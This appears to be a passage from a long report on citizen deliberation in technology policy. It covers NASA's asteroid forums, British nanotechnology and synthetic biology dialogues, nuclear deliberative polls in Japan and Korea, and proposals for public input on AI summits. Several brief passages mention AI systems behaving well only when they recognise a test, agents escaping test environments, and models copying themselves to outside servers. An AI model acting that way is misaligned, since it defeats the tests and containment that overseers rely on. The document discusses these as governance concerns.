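In November 2014, NASA and ECAST, a network specialising in citizen deliberation on science policy, held forums in Phoenix and Boston. Brookings' *NASA considers public values in its Asteroid Initiative* reports 100 participants, selected to approximate the US population. *Integrating Public Deliberation into Engineering Systems* (Tomblin, Pirtle and colleagues, 2017) describes the forums as an experiment in hearing from citizens early enough to inform engineering decisions.

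Participants considered four ways of dealing with an approaching asteroid:

- *Civil defence* means moving or sheltering the people in its path, which can work only if the asteroid is fairly small.
- *A gravity tractor* is a spacecraft that flies beside the asteroid for years and pulls it off course with its own slight gravity.
- *A kinetic impactor* is a spacecraft that rams the asteroid, as NASA's DART mission did in 2022.
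- *A nuclear blast* delivers the strongest push, but everyone else has to trust the country that launches the bomb.

The choice depends heavily on how early astronomers spot the danger. In a simple calculation that ignores orbital details, changing an asteroid's speed by two centimetres per second moves it about 6,300 kilometres over ten years, roughly the radius of the Earth. With one year's warning, the same shift requires ten times the change in speed. Laypeople can discuss a trade-off like this without knowing how to design a spacecraft.

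The forums also covered how to detect asteroids and which of two missions NASA should fly, one to capture a small asteroid whole and one to collect a boulder from a larger one. Most participants preferred the boulder mission, which NASA chose in March 2015. This is weak evidence that the forums influenced NASA, since the engineers may have wanted that mission anyway. *How Would You Defend the Planet From Asteroids?*, an account in Issues in Science and Technology based on the experiences of NASA staff, ECAST members and participants, describes some of the citizens' conclusions as unexpected.

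Participants did not set aside the threat of an asteroid impact in favour of more familiar problems. But NASA had chosen the topic and supplied the possible responses, so the forums don't show that citizens would have raised asteroids themselves. Asteroids were also an unusually comfortable subject, because no company profits from the risk and no participant had to give up a useful product to be safer. NASA, however, did have a mission to defend. The project page, CSPO's *A Participatory Technology Assessment of NASA’s Asteroid Initiative*, lists a 2015 press release titled "Innovative Study Supports Asteroid Initiative, Journey To Mars".

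### Who wants this technology, and why?

Nanotechnology, which works with structures a few billionths of a metre across, also raised fears of extinction. In 1986 the American engineer Eric Drexler described tiny machines that copy themselves and could consume the living world, a scenario that people came to call "grey goo". In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering found no evidence that such machines were possible in the foreseeable future, and concentrated on the more immediate question of whether very small particles are toxic. Experts had moved this scenario down the agenda before most of Britain's public dialogues on nanotechnology began.

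In 2008 Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) asked 44 members of the public about nanotechnology in medicine. They liked the idea of using it to detect disease early. They were more uneasy about devices that would both diagnose and treat a patient from inside the body, partly because the patient would lose control over the decision. Citizens who discuss AI often also want a person to keep the final say.

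The EPSRC and its counterpart for biology, the BBSRC, then commissioned a dialogue on synthetic biology, the design and construction of new biological parts and organisms. A total of 160 people attended workshops in London, Edinburgh, Newcastle and Llandudno in 2009 and 2010. Each group met three times (UK government, 2014). The conveners already had a long list of concerns, including safety, pollution, biosecurity, "playing God" and the gap between rich and poor (BBSRC, 2010).

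Participants were excited by much of the science, as BBSRC and EPSRC (2010) acknowledged in their reply to the findings, but participants' support was conditional. The main report, TNS-BMRB's *Synthetic Biology Dialogue* (2010), condensed what they wanted from scientists into five questions: What is the purpose? Why do you want to do it? What will you gain? What else will it do? How do you know you are right? Participants also worried that a few companies could use patents to control the technology and keep most of its benefits.

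Of the British cases, synthetic biology has the clearest potential for catastrophe, because someone could use it to build a pathogen. Biosecurity came up in the discussion but did not become the main message. Questions about purpose can also lead to discussion of catastrophic risk, so this may not be the displacement that critics of open forums expect. "Why do you want to do it?", which the Asilomar organisers had left out, is one of the most useful questions to ask a scientist who wants to make a virus more infectious.

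The conveners' motives were mixed. Claire Marris, a sociologist, argues that scientific institutions saw public attitudes as an obstacle to synthetic biology. She quotes an EPSRC document from 2009, the year the dialogue began, which warned that public fears might "obstruct research in this field", as they had with GM. A convener who holds that view may listen more carefully to complaints about communication than to doubts about whether to do the research. Three years after the dialogue, BBSRC and EPSRC (2013) described it as influential within and beyond the councils, but they were judging their own work.

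### Opening up and closing down

Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, proposed a way to compare such processes regardless of who takes part. *"Opening Up" and "Closing Down"* (Stirling, 2008) separates appraisal, the gathering of evidence and opinions, from commitment, the decision to go ahead with a particular technology or policy.

An appraisal closes down a choice if it ends in a single recommendation, and opens it up if it sets out several reasonable options and the assumptions or values that would favour each. For example, a panel considering whether a company should release a powerful AI model would close the choice down by simply recommending release. It would open the choice up by reporting that release looks best if existing safety tests are reliable, that delay looks best if they are not, and that members disagree about whether the tests are reliable.

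Experts and citizens can each open up a choice or close it down. Stirling's *Opening up or closing down?* makes this point about both participatory and analytic methods. In a small example from Asilomar, all but one member of the working group on animal viruses signed a report that would have let most experiments go ahead under existing precautions. Andrew Lewis, who did not sign, attached a page of dissent asking researchers to wait until safer viruses and bacteria were available to carry the genes. For a day, the conference could see both positions and why they differed. The group then moved towards Lewis's position and issued a joint text. In Cambridge, the lay board reached a single unanimous verdict, so in Stirling's terms it closed down the choice, even though it had involved a wider group of people in making it.

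Stirling also distinguishes three reasons people may have for involving the public: they think it is right in itself, they expect better decisions, or they want support for a decision they have already made. Conveners with the third reason are strongly tempted to close down, since a list of conditions is of little use to someone seeking approval. In *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, Stirling (2012) defends the second reason, arguing that engagement can make choices about biotechnology more rigorous as well as more democratic.

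His distinction matters for catastrophic risk because few people mention it unprompted. If three members of a panel of 40 fear that AI will escape human control, a joint recommendation can easily omit their view. A report that opens up the choice would record it, along with what would have to be true for them to be right. But somebody eventually has to decide, and officials who receive six options can pick the one they already liked, whereas a single clear demand is harder to avoid. Opening up therefore works best early, before governments have committed themselves. Cambridge needed a verdict because Harvard was waiting to build.

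### Which parallels hold for AI?

The importance of the remit is the lesson that carries over most clearly to AI governance. In most of these cases, as at Bletchley and in Snohomish, which dangers came up depended more on who set the question than on whether laypeople took part.

The lesson of "GM Nation?" about volunteers also applies to AI, but the volunteers might be biased in a different direction. Opponents of GM were the best organised, so they dominated the open forms. An open vote on AI could attract people who fear extinction, people who oppose a local data centre or people who sell AI products. A convener would have to survey a random sample to know which way the volunteers leaned.

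Cambridge also gives some reason for confidence in laypeople's judgement. In about 100 hours, its board learned enough of a difficult science to impress scientists on both sides of the argument. The board had more than twice as much time as the Snohomish assembly and a much narrower question, so an AI panel that meets for one weekend should not expect to do as well.

Other parallels fail because the earlier decisions were easier to control, or the dangers easier to measure.

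| Case | Who could act on the answer? | Could researchers measure the danger? | Who stood to gain from going ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA in Cambridge | The city, over laboratories within its borders | For accidents, largely within a few years | Universities, and soon a new industry |
| GM crops in Britain | The government, within European rules | Effects on wildlife, but long-term effects less well | Seed and chemical companies |
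| Asteroid defence | NASA and its partners | Yes, from telescope surveys and past impacts | Space agencies and contractors |
| Synthetic biology | Research councils, through their grants | Only in part | Researchers and biotechnology companies |
| Advanced AI | Several governments and companies, none of them alone | Abilities in part, but not the chance of a catastrophe | AI companies, investors and host governments |

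The most serious difference may be in local control, because a city can refuse a building permit for a laboratory but has no way to keep out the effects of a model trained elsewhere.

Money also makes AI research harder to pause. Many of the biologists who paused their work in 1974 depended on public grants, and their field was small enough for its leaders to meet in one building. Even so, commercial interest developed quickly, and two of the inventors of DNA cloning filed for a patent before most of the public knew the technique could be patented. In a case study of Asilomar as an attempt to reduce risk, Grace lists commercial involvement and the size of the field among the circumstances to consider. The companies building advanced AI have already spent enormous sums, and they would lose far more from a pause than a university laboratory did in 1974.

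The reassuring outcome of the recombinant DNA debate may not carry over to AI either. Biologists could weaken a strain of *E. coli*, test whether it survived outside the laboratory and relax the rules when it died. An AI system, unlike a microbe, may recognise that it is being tested and behave well for that reason. A citizens' panel on AI therefore can't assume, as the Cambridge board reasonably could, that a few years of careful experiments will show who was right.

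## When has public deliberation changed an actual decision?

Officials in Cambridge, Massachusetts, turned their review board's advice on genetic engineering into a local law, while the British government relied mainly on field trials after the "GM Nation?" public debate. Since the 1990s, several governments and companies have also asked the public about energy, climate and AI before making a decision. Some acted on the answer within days, and others did almost nothing. An AI forum could likewise listen to thousands of people and still make the same decision it would have made without them.

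### Two polls on nuclear power

In August 2012, 17 months after the Fukushima accident, the Japanese government was asking the public how much of the country's electricity should come from nuclear power in 2030: none, 15%, or 20–25%. The share in 2010 had been 26%. As part of this exercise, the organisers of a deliberative poll telephoned 6,849 voters, and 285 of them met for a weekend, according to *Support for nuke-free Japan rises to 47% after voter discussions*. Support for giving up nuclear power rose from 32.6% to 41.1% after participants read the briefing material, and to 46.7% after they discussed it, according to The Japan Times' *Nuclear option nixed by 50 on energy policy poll* (2012).

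South Korea held its poll five years later. President Moon Jae-in had promised to move the country away from nuclear power, and his government suspended work on two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. They were already 28.8% complete and had cost $1.4 billion. After protests about the wasted money, Moon put the question of whether to finish them to a deliberative poll.

Participedia, an online collection of case studies on public participation, describes how the Shin-Kori deliberation worked. The organisers surveyed about 20,000 people, found 5,981 who were willing to take part, and drew 500 who matched the population on age, sex and existing views about the reactors. This matching reduced the self-selection that an ordinary lottery leaves. The participants studied for a month, using a sourcebook and video lectures from both sides, and then met for three days. In the end, 471 voted, and 59.5% wanted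 construction to resume, as Jung (2017) reported in *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead*.

| Answer | First survey | Last survey |
|---|---|---|
| Japan: no nuclear power in 2030 | 32.6% | 46.7% |
| Japan: 15% nuclear | 16.8% | 15.4% |
| Japan: 20–25% nuclear | 13% | 13% |
| Japan: none of these three alone | about 38% | about 25% |
| South Korea: finish the reactors | 36.6% | 59.5% |
| South Korea: cancel them | 27.6% | 40.5% |
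| South Korea: undecided | 35.8% | not offered |

Deliberation seems to have moved opinion against nuclear power in Japan and in favour of it in Korea. In both countries, most of the change came from people who were undecided at first. Among Koreans who had an opinion in the first survey, 57% already wanted to finish the reactors, close to the final 59.5%. In Japan, the zero option's share among people who chose one of the three options rose moderately, from 52% to 62%.

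The two groups also answered different questions. The Japanese chose a long-term share for nuclear power, and the Koreans decided what to do with two partly built reactors. When the organisers asked the Koreans about the long term, 53.2% wanted less nuclear power. At least one participant in eight must have wanted to finish the reactors and then rely less on nuclear power. These views are compatible, but a convener who had asked only one of the questions would have reported a pro-nuclear or an anti-nuclear public, depending on the question.

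### What the two governments did

Moon accepted the result within days. According to World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision*, he asked supporters of his promise to cancel the reactors to respect the result too. He also followed the participants' other answer by ruling out new reactors. His successor, Yoon Suk Yeol, dropped that policy after taking office in 2022.

This is one of the clearest cases of influence on record, because the president did the opposite of what he had promised before the vote. He may, however, have come to regret the promise and welcomed a respectable way out. The process also had faults. Participants complained that an hour was too short for nine or ten people to discuss a topic, especially as each group had to spend part of it agreeing on a question for the experts.

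Events in Japan were messier because the deliberative poll was only one part of a "national debate" that also included public hearings and 89,124 written comments, nearly 90% of them in favour of ending nuclear power. White (2015) interviewed many of the people involved for *Japan's 2012 National Debate on Energy and Environment Policy*. Crowds also protested outside the prime minister's office every Friday, with about 200,000 people at the largest protest, according to the organisers. In early September the governing party proposed using every available policy to make zero nuclear power possible in the 2030s, and a council of ministers adopted this target a week later.

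Before the debate, many observers had expected the government to choose 15%. Ken'ichi Shimomura, an official who helped draft the strategy, told White that it would have chosen 15% without the debate and the protests. His testimony is strong, but it credits the two together, so it is unclear how much the 285 people in the deliberative poll contributed. White thinks the poll strongly influenced how officials interpreted the whole debate, partly because its participants were randomly selected and more open to changing their minds than people who had volunteered a comment.

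The new policy lasted about three months. The cabinet declined to endorse the strategy in full and agreed only to take it "into account" while reviewing policy flexibly. *Nuclear Energy Policy and the National Deliberative Poll* (2014), a summary by the poll's researchers, says the cabinet decided in line with the recommendation, but White's account of the wording suggests this overstates how closely the cabinet followed it. In December 2012 the governing party lost an election, and the new government restarted the energy review without any documents from the national debate. Its 2014 plan called nuclear power an important source of base-load electricity.

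Exit polls in that election showed that most voters still wanted to phase out nuclear power, but few had chosen a party because of it. Concern about AI in the United States is currently weak in the same way, since very few of the voters who expect extinction treat AI as a leading political issue. A government that ignores a deliberation on such a subject loses few votes over it at the next election.

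Some parts of the Japanese policy did not last even until the election. The governing party had also wanted to reconsider exporting reactors and reprocessing nuclear fuel, but it dropped both plans within a week under pressure from industry, foreign governments and the region that stored the waste. Neither issue had been a focus of the national debate, so ministers could back down without appearing to defy the public.

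### The Texas electricity polls

Between 1996 and 1998, eight Texas electric utilities held deliberative polls of their customers to help plan future supply. Galbraith and Price (2013), in *How Public Got Behind TX Wind Power*, report that the share of participants willing to pay more each month for renewable energy rose from an average of 52% to 84% across the eight polls. In Houston, most people were unwilling to pay anything extra before the polling weekend, but afterwards most would pay at least $6.50 a month (UT Austin, *Houston residents show dramatic shift in opinion about future energy sources*, 1998).

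The National Civic League's *Deliberative Polling and the Rise of Wind Power in Texas* notes that eight separate groups gave much the same answer. This makes the result more reliable than one from any single weekend. But the price was hypothetical, and promising a few dollars in a survey is easier than paying them.

Pat Wood, the state's chief electricity regulator, attended the first event, in the petrochemical port of Corpus Christi. A participant asked for a law to encourage renewable energy. Wood replied that the market would supply whatever customers demanded. The man slammed his hand on the podium and complained that the public paid Wood well to do nothing, and much of the room voiced agreement. Wood later said that the change in support over the weekend had opened his eyes.

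In 1999 Texas passed a law that restructured its electricity market and required 2,000 megawatts of new renewable capacity by 2009. The state reached that target in 2005 and later became the country's largest producer of wind power. *Listening to Customers*, a report for the US government's National Renewable Energy Laboratory, credits the polls with helping to add more than 1,000 megawatts of the new capacity. Ronald Lehr, who co-wrote the report, had helped organise the polls.

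The polls may not deserve most of the credit. Governor George W. Bush had already told Wood to "get smart on wind" before the first poll. Hurlbut (2008), in *A Look Behind the Texas Renewable Portfolio Standard*, agrees that political leaders gave the polls great weight, but thinks the renewable target would probably have failed as a separate bill. It passed because it was attached to the market restructuring, which the leadership badly wanted, and because it won environmental groups over to that plan.

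The political scientist Leah Stokes offers another explanation, summarised in Stanford Social Innovation Review. A foundation had spent years funding two kinds of campaigners in Texas: the Environmental Defense Fund, which worked with politicians it knew, and Public Citizen, which organised petitions and visits to legislators. After testing rival hypotheses, Stokes concluded that the environmental provisions would have failed without this money.

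These accounts can all be true, because a law may need several things at once. The polls gave campaigners good evidence that ordinary Texans were on their side, and campaigners took that evidence to the legislature. Karl Rábago of the Environmental Defense Fund was at the Corpus Christi event, where he flew a kite at lunchtime to draw attention to the wind. Tax credits, easy permitting and new transmission lines also contributed to the later growth of wind power, and they matter much more today than the 1999 target does, according to an interview in Inside Climate News' *How Utility Companies and States Shaped America's Clean Energy Transition*.

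### France and the climate summit in Copenhagen

The French Citizens' Convention for Climate had more time and a more prominent sponsor than any of these. President Macron's government convened it after protests against a fuel tax. Between October 2019 and June 2020, 150 people chosen by lot worked out how to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, in a socially fair way. They made 149 proposals, which Macron had promised to pass on "without filter" to parliament, to voters in a referendum, or to the officials who write regulations.

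President Macron immediately rejected three of the proposals from the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, including a lower speed limit on motorways and a tax on dividends. In February 2021, the convention's members gave the government's response an average grade of 3.3 out of 10. A climate law followed in August. The government claimed to have carried out around a hundred proposals at least in part, but the environmental news site Reporterre found that it had adopted only about 10% unchanged.

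Much of the gap comes from different ways of counting weakened proposals. The members wanted to ban domestic flights where a train could make the trip in under four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half hours. The government could count this proposal as adopted. Reporterre could count it as changed, and a member who cared about emissions could call it a failure, since the shorter limit affected only a few routes. Neither count separates out the measures France would have taken anyway.

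World Wide Views on Global Warming is closer in form to what supporters of a citizens' track want for AI. On 26 September 2009, about 4,000 people in 38 countries spent a day discussing the same questions with the same briefing material. The Danish Board of Technology, which advised Denmark's parliament, coordinated the event so that negotiators would have the results before the UN climate summit in Copenhagen that December. About nine in ten participants said a deal there was urgent, and a similar share wanted rich countries to cut their emissions by at least 25% by 2020.

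The governments in Copenhagen failed to agree a binding treaty and only took note of a short accord in which each country set its own target. A large and nearly unanimous international deliberation had finished ten weeks before the summit, but it had no visible effect on the outcome. The main obstacles were disputes among large emitters that no citizens' event could have settled. The results of the online consultation before the Paris AI summit also arrived about ten weeks ahead, and had little more effect.

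World Wide Views also gave participants only a day, and OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020) lists it as the briefest of the models it compares. The organisers had to fix the questions in advance to coordinate 38 countries, so participants could choose among answers but had little room to work out a compromise that negotiators had not thought of.

### Counting what happens to proposals

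Famous cases are a poor guide to what usually happens, since people write about the successes and the scandals. In *Cherry-picking participation*, Font, Smith and colleagues (2018) followed 571 proposals from 39 local processes in three Spanish regions. Most of the processes were open to volunteers or established groups, and the subjects ranged from paving a road to women's safety at night. The researchers used official records and 162 interviews to find out what had happened to each proposal three to seven years later.

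The towns had fully carried out 36% of the proposals, changed or partly carried out about 32%, and rejected or abandoned the remaining 32%. In 32 of the 39 processes, they fully carried out some proposals but not others. The study's statistical model shows that the towns did not choose at random which proposals to carry out.

| Feature of the proposal or process | Chance of being fully carried out with it | Chance without it |
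|---|---|---|
| Both ruling politicians and responsible officials fully support it | 46% | 17% |
| Low cost rather than high cost | 49% | 24% |
| Outside funding is available | 49% | 31% |
| Does not challenge existing policy | 42% | 26% |
| Comes from participatory budgeting, where residents allocate money already set aside | 51% | 30% |
| Process had facilitators, outside consultants and good information, rather than none of these | 45% | 24% |

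A town's size and wealth made no significant difference. Internal support was the strongest predictor, but the figure may be too high because the researchers relied partly on interviews years later, when officials may well have remembered supporting whatever they ended up doing.

The 36% includes proposals that the towns would have carried out anyway, which Pfeffer's stricter test excludes. There may be many of these, since proposals that fit existing policy were more likely to succeed.

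### Which processes get counted

The OECD's 2020 review covers 289 deliberative processes between 1986 and 2019. In 66% of the cases with data, the authority discussed the recommendations with participants face to face. It gave a public response through official channels and the media in 42%, and it also followed up with participants directly in only 24%.

These figures probably make public deliberation look more influential than it generally is, because the OECD included a process only if a public authority had commissioned it and had agreed to respond to the recommendations or act on them (Chwalisz, *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*). That condition makes sense for a study of how governments use deliberation, but it excludes many cases in which the recommendations were ignored. The People's Panel on AI would not qualify, since a campaign group convened it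 and no government had agreed to respond.

Missing data adds another bias. The OECD found that authorities carried out most of the recommendations from 76% of processes, but it had this data for only 55 of the 289, so the figure represents about 42 successes. The true rate could be anywhere from about 15%, if the other 234 processes all failed by this measure, to about 96%, if they all succeeded. It is presumably between these extremes, but probably below 76%, because an authority that has ignored a report has little reason to publish a progress update.

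Half of the OECD's cases were local, and urban planning was the most common topic. A city council that asks residents about a park usually owns the park and can act on their advice. Only 3% of the processes were international, so the overall rate is very weak evidence about summits. Chwalisz also acknowledges that the search favoured English- and French-speaking countries.

The database has since more than doubled, and the processes in member countries alone have involved more than 80,000 people, according to OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation*. Governments evidently find these processes useful, and many that try one hold another. This does not show that they follow the advice, because a government can also value a process for calming a dispute.

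In *Deliberative Impacts* (2006), the political theorists Robert Goodin and John Dryzek drew up a list of ways in which a mini-public can matter, and most of them would never show up in a count of adopted proposals:

- making the policy itself
- having its recommendations taken up by those who make policy
- informing public debate
- testing whether the public would accept a proposal once people understood it
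- making a decision more legitimate
- building confidence in a policy and a constituency for it
- overseeing what officials do
- helping participants to resist being co-opted by those in power

The Texas polls worked largely by building a constituency and showing the regulator what informed customers would accept. The Korean poll gave legitimacy to a decision that half the country would otherwise have resented. Counting these effects is fairer to public deliberation than tallying only changed decisions, but it also makes claims of influence harder to disprove, since nearly any convener can say its process informed a debate. Legitimacy is also just as useful to a convener whose policy is bad.

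### Public comments on AI policy

Governments have mostly consulted the public on AI by inviting written comments. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared three such consultations from 2023 and 2024. Australia received 510 submissions on responsible AI, the United States 326 on models whose weights anyone can download, and Colombia 73 on a national plan for AI. The American total is about one response per million people.

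Colombia's ministry gave people just over a week to comment on the draft plan, and one respondent had trouble finding it. The ministry published the final plan six days after the deadline, with the same structure and content as the draft. When Moreno asked what had happened to the comments, the ministry replied that its staff had analysed them carefully and added the relevant ones, but the final text did not identify any changes.

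The US agency asked nine main questions and 52 sub-questions, which few members of the public could have answered in full. It said it had listened, but did not explain how the comments affected its report. Australia did better. It invited comments, held meetings, published an account of what people had said, and set up a temporary expert group in response to calls for specialised oversight. Even so, Aaronson and Moreno judged that none of the three governments had been responsive, because none had really changed its policy.

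This finding is based mainly on what governments published, so it could have missed some influence. The American case shows how hard it is to tell whether the public changed a decision. Many of the individuals who wrote in argued for keeping open models available, and the agency's July 2024 report advised against restricting them for the time being. Their comments may have persuaded the agency, or it may have agreed with them from the start or listened to the companies and universities that also responded.

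The direction of those comments matters for catastrophic risk. The agency was asking partly because someone could use a powerful open model to help make a weapon, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Many of the people who chose to comment build or use such models. The open consultation may therefore have worked against a precaution that some experts wanted, though more because of who chose to comment than because the public was indifferent.

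### Two companies that changed a text

AI companies have sometimes acted on public input more directly than governments have. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a "constitution", the list of principles Anthropic uses to train its models. Participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and the researchers turned the statements with broad support into principles.

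Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues found in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) that about half of the public's principles overlapped with those Anthropic had written. The public put more emphasis on balanced and objective answers and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers then trained one model on the public's principles and another on the company's. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. But the public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, such as age and disability.

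The evidence that public input caused the change is unusually good here, because the researchers could build models with and without it and compare them. A government can't run the same year both with and without a citizens' assembly. But the model built with public input was an experiment rather than a product, and the lasting change was smaller. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its commercial models.

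In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible chatbot answers to sensitive questions. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and found that they mostly agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI drafted possible amendments, adopted some, and postponed or rejected others. This was a survey, not a deliberation, and OpenAI decided which disagreements deserved a change.

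OpenAI's earlier exercise, in which Americans ranked the risks of AI, was supposed to have a larger effect. *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* (Andresen, 2023), an article on OpenAI's forum, said the ranking would inform how the company tested models and when it released them. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* made the same prediction. OpenAI's formal response to the ranking mostly listed work it was already doing. A company can reword a document quickly, but a new condition for release may delay a product worth billions of dollars.

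In both projects that changed a text, the company asked how a chatbot should behave, but not whether to build a more powerful model, how fast to do so or who should be able to stop it.

### Who gets listened to

Conveners are much more likely to act on the public's recommendations when they can do so alone. South Korea's government could restart the reactors by itself, and Anthropic could add a principle to its own list. In Copenhagen, the citizens' recommendations needed the consent of nearly 200 governments, none of which had asked for them. Committing to act before the result is known also helps, as Moon's commitment did. But Macron's shows that a promise to act on 149 different proposals is harder to keep, and easier to be vague about, than a promise to act on one vote.

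The effect of a deliberation depends on both its timing and the kind of question put to the public. The polls that had the most effect reached officials while they were choosing between options they already considered possible. Japanese ministers were considering zero, 15% and 20–25%, and public pressure seems to have moved them from one towards another. It is far rarer for a deliberation to introduce a new option that officials then adopt.

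Whether a result lasts depends on its allies. In Texas, campaigners, a regulator and a large bill that needed votes helped the target become law. Huge crowds supported the Japanese target, but it was protected only by an ambiguous cabinet decision and was dropped when the government left office.

Cost and fit with existing policy are the best-measured conditions, and they are a problem for anyone who wants public participation to reduce catastrophic risk. Suppose a citizens' panel makes ten cheap recommendations about near-term harms, such as labels on AI-generated images, and ten expensive ones about catastrophe, such as independent testing before any powerful model is released. If governments fully carried out cheap and expensive proposals at the same rates as Spanish towns did, they would carry out about five of the cheap recommendations and two of the expensive ones. Someone who saw only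 the results would conclude that the public had steered policy towards near-term harms, although the panel had given both subjects equal weight.

The real gap could easily be wider, because limits on powerful models also challenge existing policy in most countries and require agreement among several governments. Experts face the same obstacle, as the abandoned Seoul plan for risk thresholds shows.

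## How could a forum admit the public and still deal with catastrophic risk?

A government that wants public advice on catastrophic risk faces two difficulties: citizens seldom raise the subject unprompted, and officials rarely carry out expensive recommendations. Researchers and campaigners have proposed splitting a summit in two, dividing the work between citizens and specialists, or asking a global assembly to set the pace of AI development.

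### A small track and a broad one

Shortly before the Paris summit of February 2025, Velasco and colleagues proposed that future summits run on two tracks. Track 1 would cover governance of the most capable AI systems. Its members would qualify by criteria such as AI capability or having a leading developer under their jurisdiction. The proposal suggested 15 countries and the European Union as members, and the leading AI companies could attend as observers. Track 2 would include more countries and other participants to discuss how advanced AI could serve the public interest.

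The argument for this split is that a small group can reach firm agreements, while countries with fewer resources already have seats in other institutions that deal with AI more broadly. The case looked stronger after the New Delhi summit, whose declaration left out frontier AI altogether, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. Velasco and colleagues renewed the proposal in July 2026 so that wider public engagement would not take away from work on frontier AI.

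Track 2, the public track, would decide very little. Velasco and colleagues recommend concentrating political declarations in Track 1, whose members would also choose their own agenda and the future hosts. Track 2 could still produce something useful, such as a fund for public-interest AI. But the plan includes no lottery or public vote, so "broader" participation mostly means more governments and organisations. Track 2 is also mainly about opportunities, so it would be a poor place for a citizen to raise fears about losing control of AI.

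It is also unclear whether two tracks would have kept catastrophic risk on the agenda in Paris and New Delhi. France, India and the United States are all on the suggested list for Track 1, and each host would keep the final say over what its summit produces. A shared agenda would make it harder for one host to drop the subject, but it would not stop several members from dropping it if they all wanted to.

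A fairly small change would give the public some influence. A mini-public could send its recommendations to Track 1, whose members would have to answer them in writing. The Citizens' Track campaign wants a similar link between local deliberation and the United Nations.

### Citizens set the limits, specialists handle the incident

Some supporters of citizens' assemblies would give the public and specialists separate tasks instead of seats in the same meeting. Suppose an AI agent breaks out of a company's test environment. An assembly would have decided long beforehand how much risk is acceptable and what officials may do in an emergency, such as ordering the company to switch off a model for two weeks. Specialists would work out what went wrong, and officials would act within those limits. A second assembly would later review whether the company and the officials had kept to them.

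The reasoning is that citizens are as qualified as anyone to judge how much danger is worth accepting for the benefits of AI. But they are badly placed to diagnose a technical failure, because that takes expertise, speed and sometimes information that would be dangerous to spread.

A limit on risk has little effect until somebody estimates the risk. Suppose an assembly accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model causes a catastrophe. One group of specialists puts the chance at 1 in 100,000, and another at 1 in 100. The assembly would permit the model if it used the first estimate and forbid it if it used the second, so whoever picks the specialists makes the decision. AI researchers disagree at least this widely.

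Citizens could avoid some of this by setting conditions that testers can observe. A rule such as "No release if the model can copy itself to an outside server" requires less judgement than one based on a probability, although a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

Reviewing conduct afterwards would also be impossible after the worst catastrophes, because they would leave nobody to do it. It suits near misses, such as the escapes by AI agents in 2026, where a public finding of fault could change what companies do next.

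### A global assembly to set the pace

The most ambitious proposal comes from Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), they propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. They and Andrew Sorota had called for a global deliberation on AI in 2023, in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*.

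Landemore and Tang start from 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei called for slower progress in AI and promised outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Sam Altman agreed within hours and made the same promise. Landemore and Tang argue that the race continues anyway because the competition among companies is part of a larger one between Washington and Beijing. American companies and officials use the competition with Beijing as their main argument against binding rules, so ending it would remove the best excuse for the race among companies.

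Landemore and Tang think such a race is closer to a stag hunt, a game named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, than to a prisoner's dilemma, as many people describe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the others go hungry. No hunter prefers the hare, so one would go after it only for fear that somebody else will leave first.

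Invented numbers show how this works for a company with five rivals. Higher numbers are better for the company.

| | All five rivals slow down | At least one rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company slows down | 10 | 0 |
| The company races | 4 | 4 |

Slowing down is the better choice for the company if the chance that all five rivals also slow down is above 40%. If it thinks each rival is 80% likely to slow down, independently of the others, the chance that all five will is only 33%, so it races. If it can become 95% sure of each, the chance rises to 77%, and it slows down without anyone forcing it or changing what it wants. In a prisoner's dilemma, the payoff for racing while everyone else slows down might be 12 instead of 4, and the company would then race however much it trusted its rivals.

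In a stag hunt, then, the players need assurance more than coercion. Landemore and Tang say assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides find credible. The promised evaluators could supply part of the verification, but companies choose them and set the risk thresholds they apply. A rival company could suspect that the evaluators were lenient or that the threshold was set just above the model's abilities, and a rival government would have even more reason for suspicion. These suspicions are a reason to have a witness that neither the companies nor the governments control.

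On this argument, the assembly would matter because people believed it, even if it had no power to command anyone. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, a related plan from the same summer, compares the force of a global text on AI to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce the text, but governments and campaigners would cite it, and those who ignored it would damage their reputations. Landemore also suggests excluding them from joint safety research and favourable deals on chips, but governments and companies would have to do that, because an assembly does not supply chips.

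The argument fails if one of the main players really prefers winning to a mutual slowdown. President Trump opposed a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that he also said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology. If he means this, the American government is playing a prisoner's dilemma, and no witness can persuade it to slow down by reassuring it.

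The public may see the competition over AI differently than governments do. Hendrix found that in five polls, between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. A global assembly might show two competing countries that people in both would accept a slowdown. But most Americans who worry about AI do not base their vote on it, so a president could ignore them with little political risk.

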